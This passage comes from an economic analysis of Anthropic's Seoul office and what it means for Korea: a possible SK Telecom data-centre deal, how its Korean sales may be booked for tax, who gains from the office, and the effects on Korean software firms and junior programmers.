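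A data centre would involve far more money. In July 2026, SK Telecom and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding on building a gigawatt-scale AI data centre in Korea. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic would take part in SK Telecom's project, and the two companies would work out the details later. As of mid-November, I found no confirmation that they had signed a contract setting how much computing Anthropic would use and for how long.

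That contract would matter more than the memorandum, because SK Telecom wants to sign up customers before it raises most of the money. Its subsidiary SK Hyper is negotiating with three or four global companies, hopes to have enough demand for the first stage by mid-2027, and plans to start operating in the second half of 2029. SK Telecom (2026) announced in July that it would pursue up to 15 gigawatts in total, with the first 5 opening in stages from 2029.

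If Anthropic became a tenant, it would pay a Korean company for computing, which would offset some of what Koreans pay for Claude. Construction would also create work for several years, but data centres employ few people once they are running, and much of the cost goes on processors from American designers. SK Telecom could sell its Anthropic shares to help pay for a data centre that it then rents to Anthropic, which would make its income depend on Anthropic's rent.

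### Where Anthropic books its Korean sales

Anthropic may not pay Korean tax on everything it sells in Korea, even though it has an office in Seoul. A foreign technology company can have Korean customers sign contracts with a company abroad, which records the revenue and pays a Korean subsidiary to find and support customers. Korea taxes the subsidiary's profit, but it normally can't tax the business profits of the company abroad unless that company has its own taxable presence in Korea.

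Google Korea, the best-known example, reported revenue of about 387 billion won for 2024 and corporate tax of about 17 billion won. Korean finance scholars estimated that Google's sales in the country could be as high as 11.3 trillion won, almost thirty times the reported figure. Much of the difference comes from business such as the Google Play app store, which Google runs for Korea through a company in Singapore. The estimate is uncertain because Google does not publish its total Korean sales.

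Recording the sales in Korea would not necessarily fix this. Suppose a customer pays 100 million won for Claude, and finding and supporting that customer costs the Seoul office 10 million won:

| | American parent signs the contract | Anthropic Korea signs the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue recorded in Korea | 10.8 million won, paid by the parent | 100 million won, paid by the customer |
| Payment to the parent for Claude | none | 88 million won |
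| Office costs | 10 million won | 10 million won |
| Profit taxable in Korea | 0.8 million won | 2 million won |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the price the parent charges its subsidiary can matter more than which company signs the contract. Tax authorities can challenge that price if unrelated companies would not have agreed to it.

How Anthropic does this in Korea is not public. Its subsidiary's registered purposes include selling and licensing AI software, so Anthropic Korea could sign contracts itself, though it may not. Korea requires limited companies above a certain size to publish audited accounts, which is how Google Korea's figures became public. If Anthropic Korea is large enough, its accounts for 2026 should appear in spring 2027.

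For now, Korea probably has little tax revenue at stake. ZDNet Korea reported that Anthropic was still losing money in early November, so there may be little profit to tax in any country. If a parent company pays its subsidiary's costs plus a small margin, the subsidiary makes a taxable profit even when the parent loses money, so this arrangement could benefit Korea for a few years. It would cost Korea a lot of tax revenue if Anthropic became very profitable. Korea can collect 10% value-added tax on digital services sold to consumers, wherever the seller books its profits.

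### Which gains depend on the office

| Gain | Who receives it | Does it depend on the Seoul office? |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the value of early shares | SK Telecom, LG, venture investors | No |
| Memory chip sales | SK hynix, Samsung Electronics | No |
| Rent from a Korean data centre | SK Telecom, if Anthropic signs a contract | Probably not |
| Fees for installing and reselling Claude | LG CNS, Samsung SDS, smaller resellers | Partly |
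| Salaries and local spending | Anthropic's Seoul staff and suppliers | Yes |
| Tax on the subsidiary's profit | The Korean government | Yes |

The office's contribution to the integrators' income is the hardest to judge. LG CNS signed its contract for Claude about a week before the office opened, and could have bought and resold Claude through Amazon without any Anthropic staff in Seoul. Local staff can still speed up sales by training partners and answering customers' questions in Korean. They are also likely to increase what Koreans pay Anthropic, which is why Anthropic hired them.

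SK Telecom's paper gain at the first day's close equals more than three and a half years of Korean card payments to Anthropic at October's rate of about 109 billion won a month, so it is fair to say that Korea has done well so far. But the comparison leaves out large companies that pay by invoice, and card payments are growing quickly. The gain belongs to SK Telecom's shareholders, many of whom may be foreign, while the payments come from thousands of Korean companies and individuals, who benefit only if Claude is worth more to them than it costs.

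### Korean software firms and junior programmers

Sceptics worry most about the companies and workers that Claude competes with. One fear is that investors will fund Anthropic instead of Korean AI developers. 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] 앤트로픽에 돈 몰리는데…IPO 앞둔 업스테이지, 자금 확보 '고심'*, reported that Upstage, one of the three teams left in the national model project, was struggling with how to raise money before its stock market listing. In the United States, AI companies can raise huge sums from the stock market, and the Canadian government has begun buying stakes in AI companies directly.

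Upstage's difficulty is weak evidence that Anthropic took money from it. The fall in AI shares that hurt Anthropic on its second day of trading would also make investors wary of a smaller developer. Anthropic would also have listed in New York even without an office in Seoul.

The effect on other software firms will depend on what they sell. Channel Corp can use Claude to improve its customer-service product. A firm that sells a simple tool for summarising documents may lose customers to Claude. Integrators could both gain and lose, because they earn fees for installing Claude but also charge clients for programming that Claude can do more cheaply.

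Junior programmers have the most to fear, since companies often give them the routine coding that Claude Code does well. Economists at the Bank of Korea reported in October 2025 that Koreans aged 15 to 29 had lost 211,000 jobs over three years, 208,000 of them in industries highly exposed to AI. Youth employment in computer programming and systems integration fell by about 11%. Over the same period, employment rose among people in their fifties, including in exposed industries. This fits the idea that AI replaces beginners' tasks more easily than experienced judgment.

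The study does not prove that AI caused the whole fall, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and some would have cut back anyway. The study period ended before Anthropic's office opened, and few Koreans used Claude then, so the office can't explain the fall. It could add to the pressure now, because its sales staff are trying to get more companies to use Claude Code. Naver, LG CNS and Samsung SDS could provide much better evidence by publishing how many beginners they hire each year.
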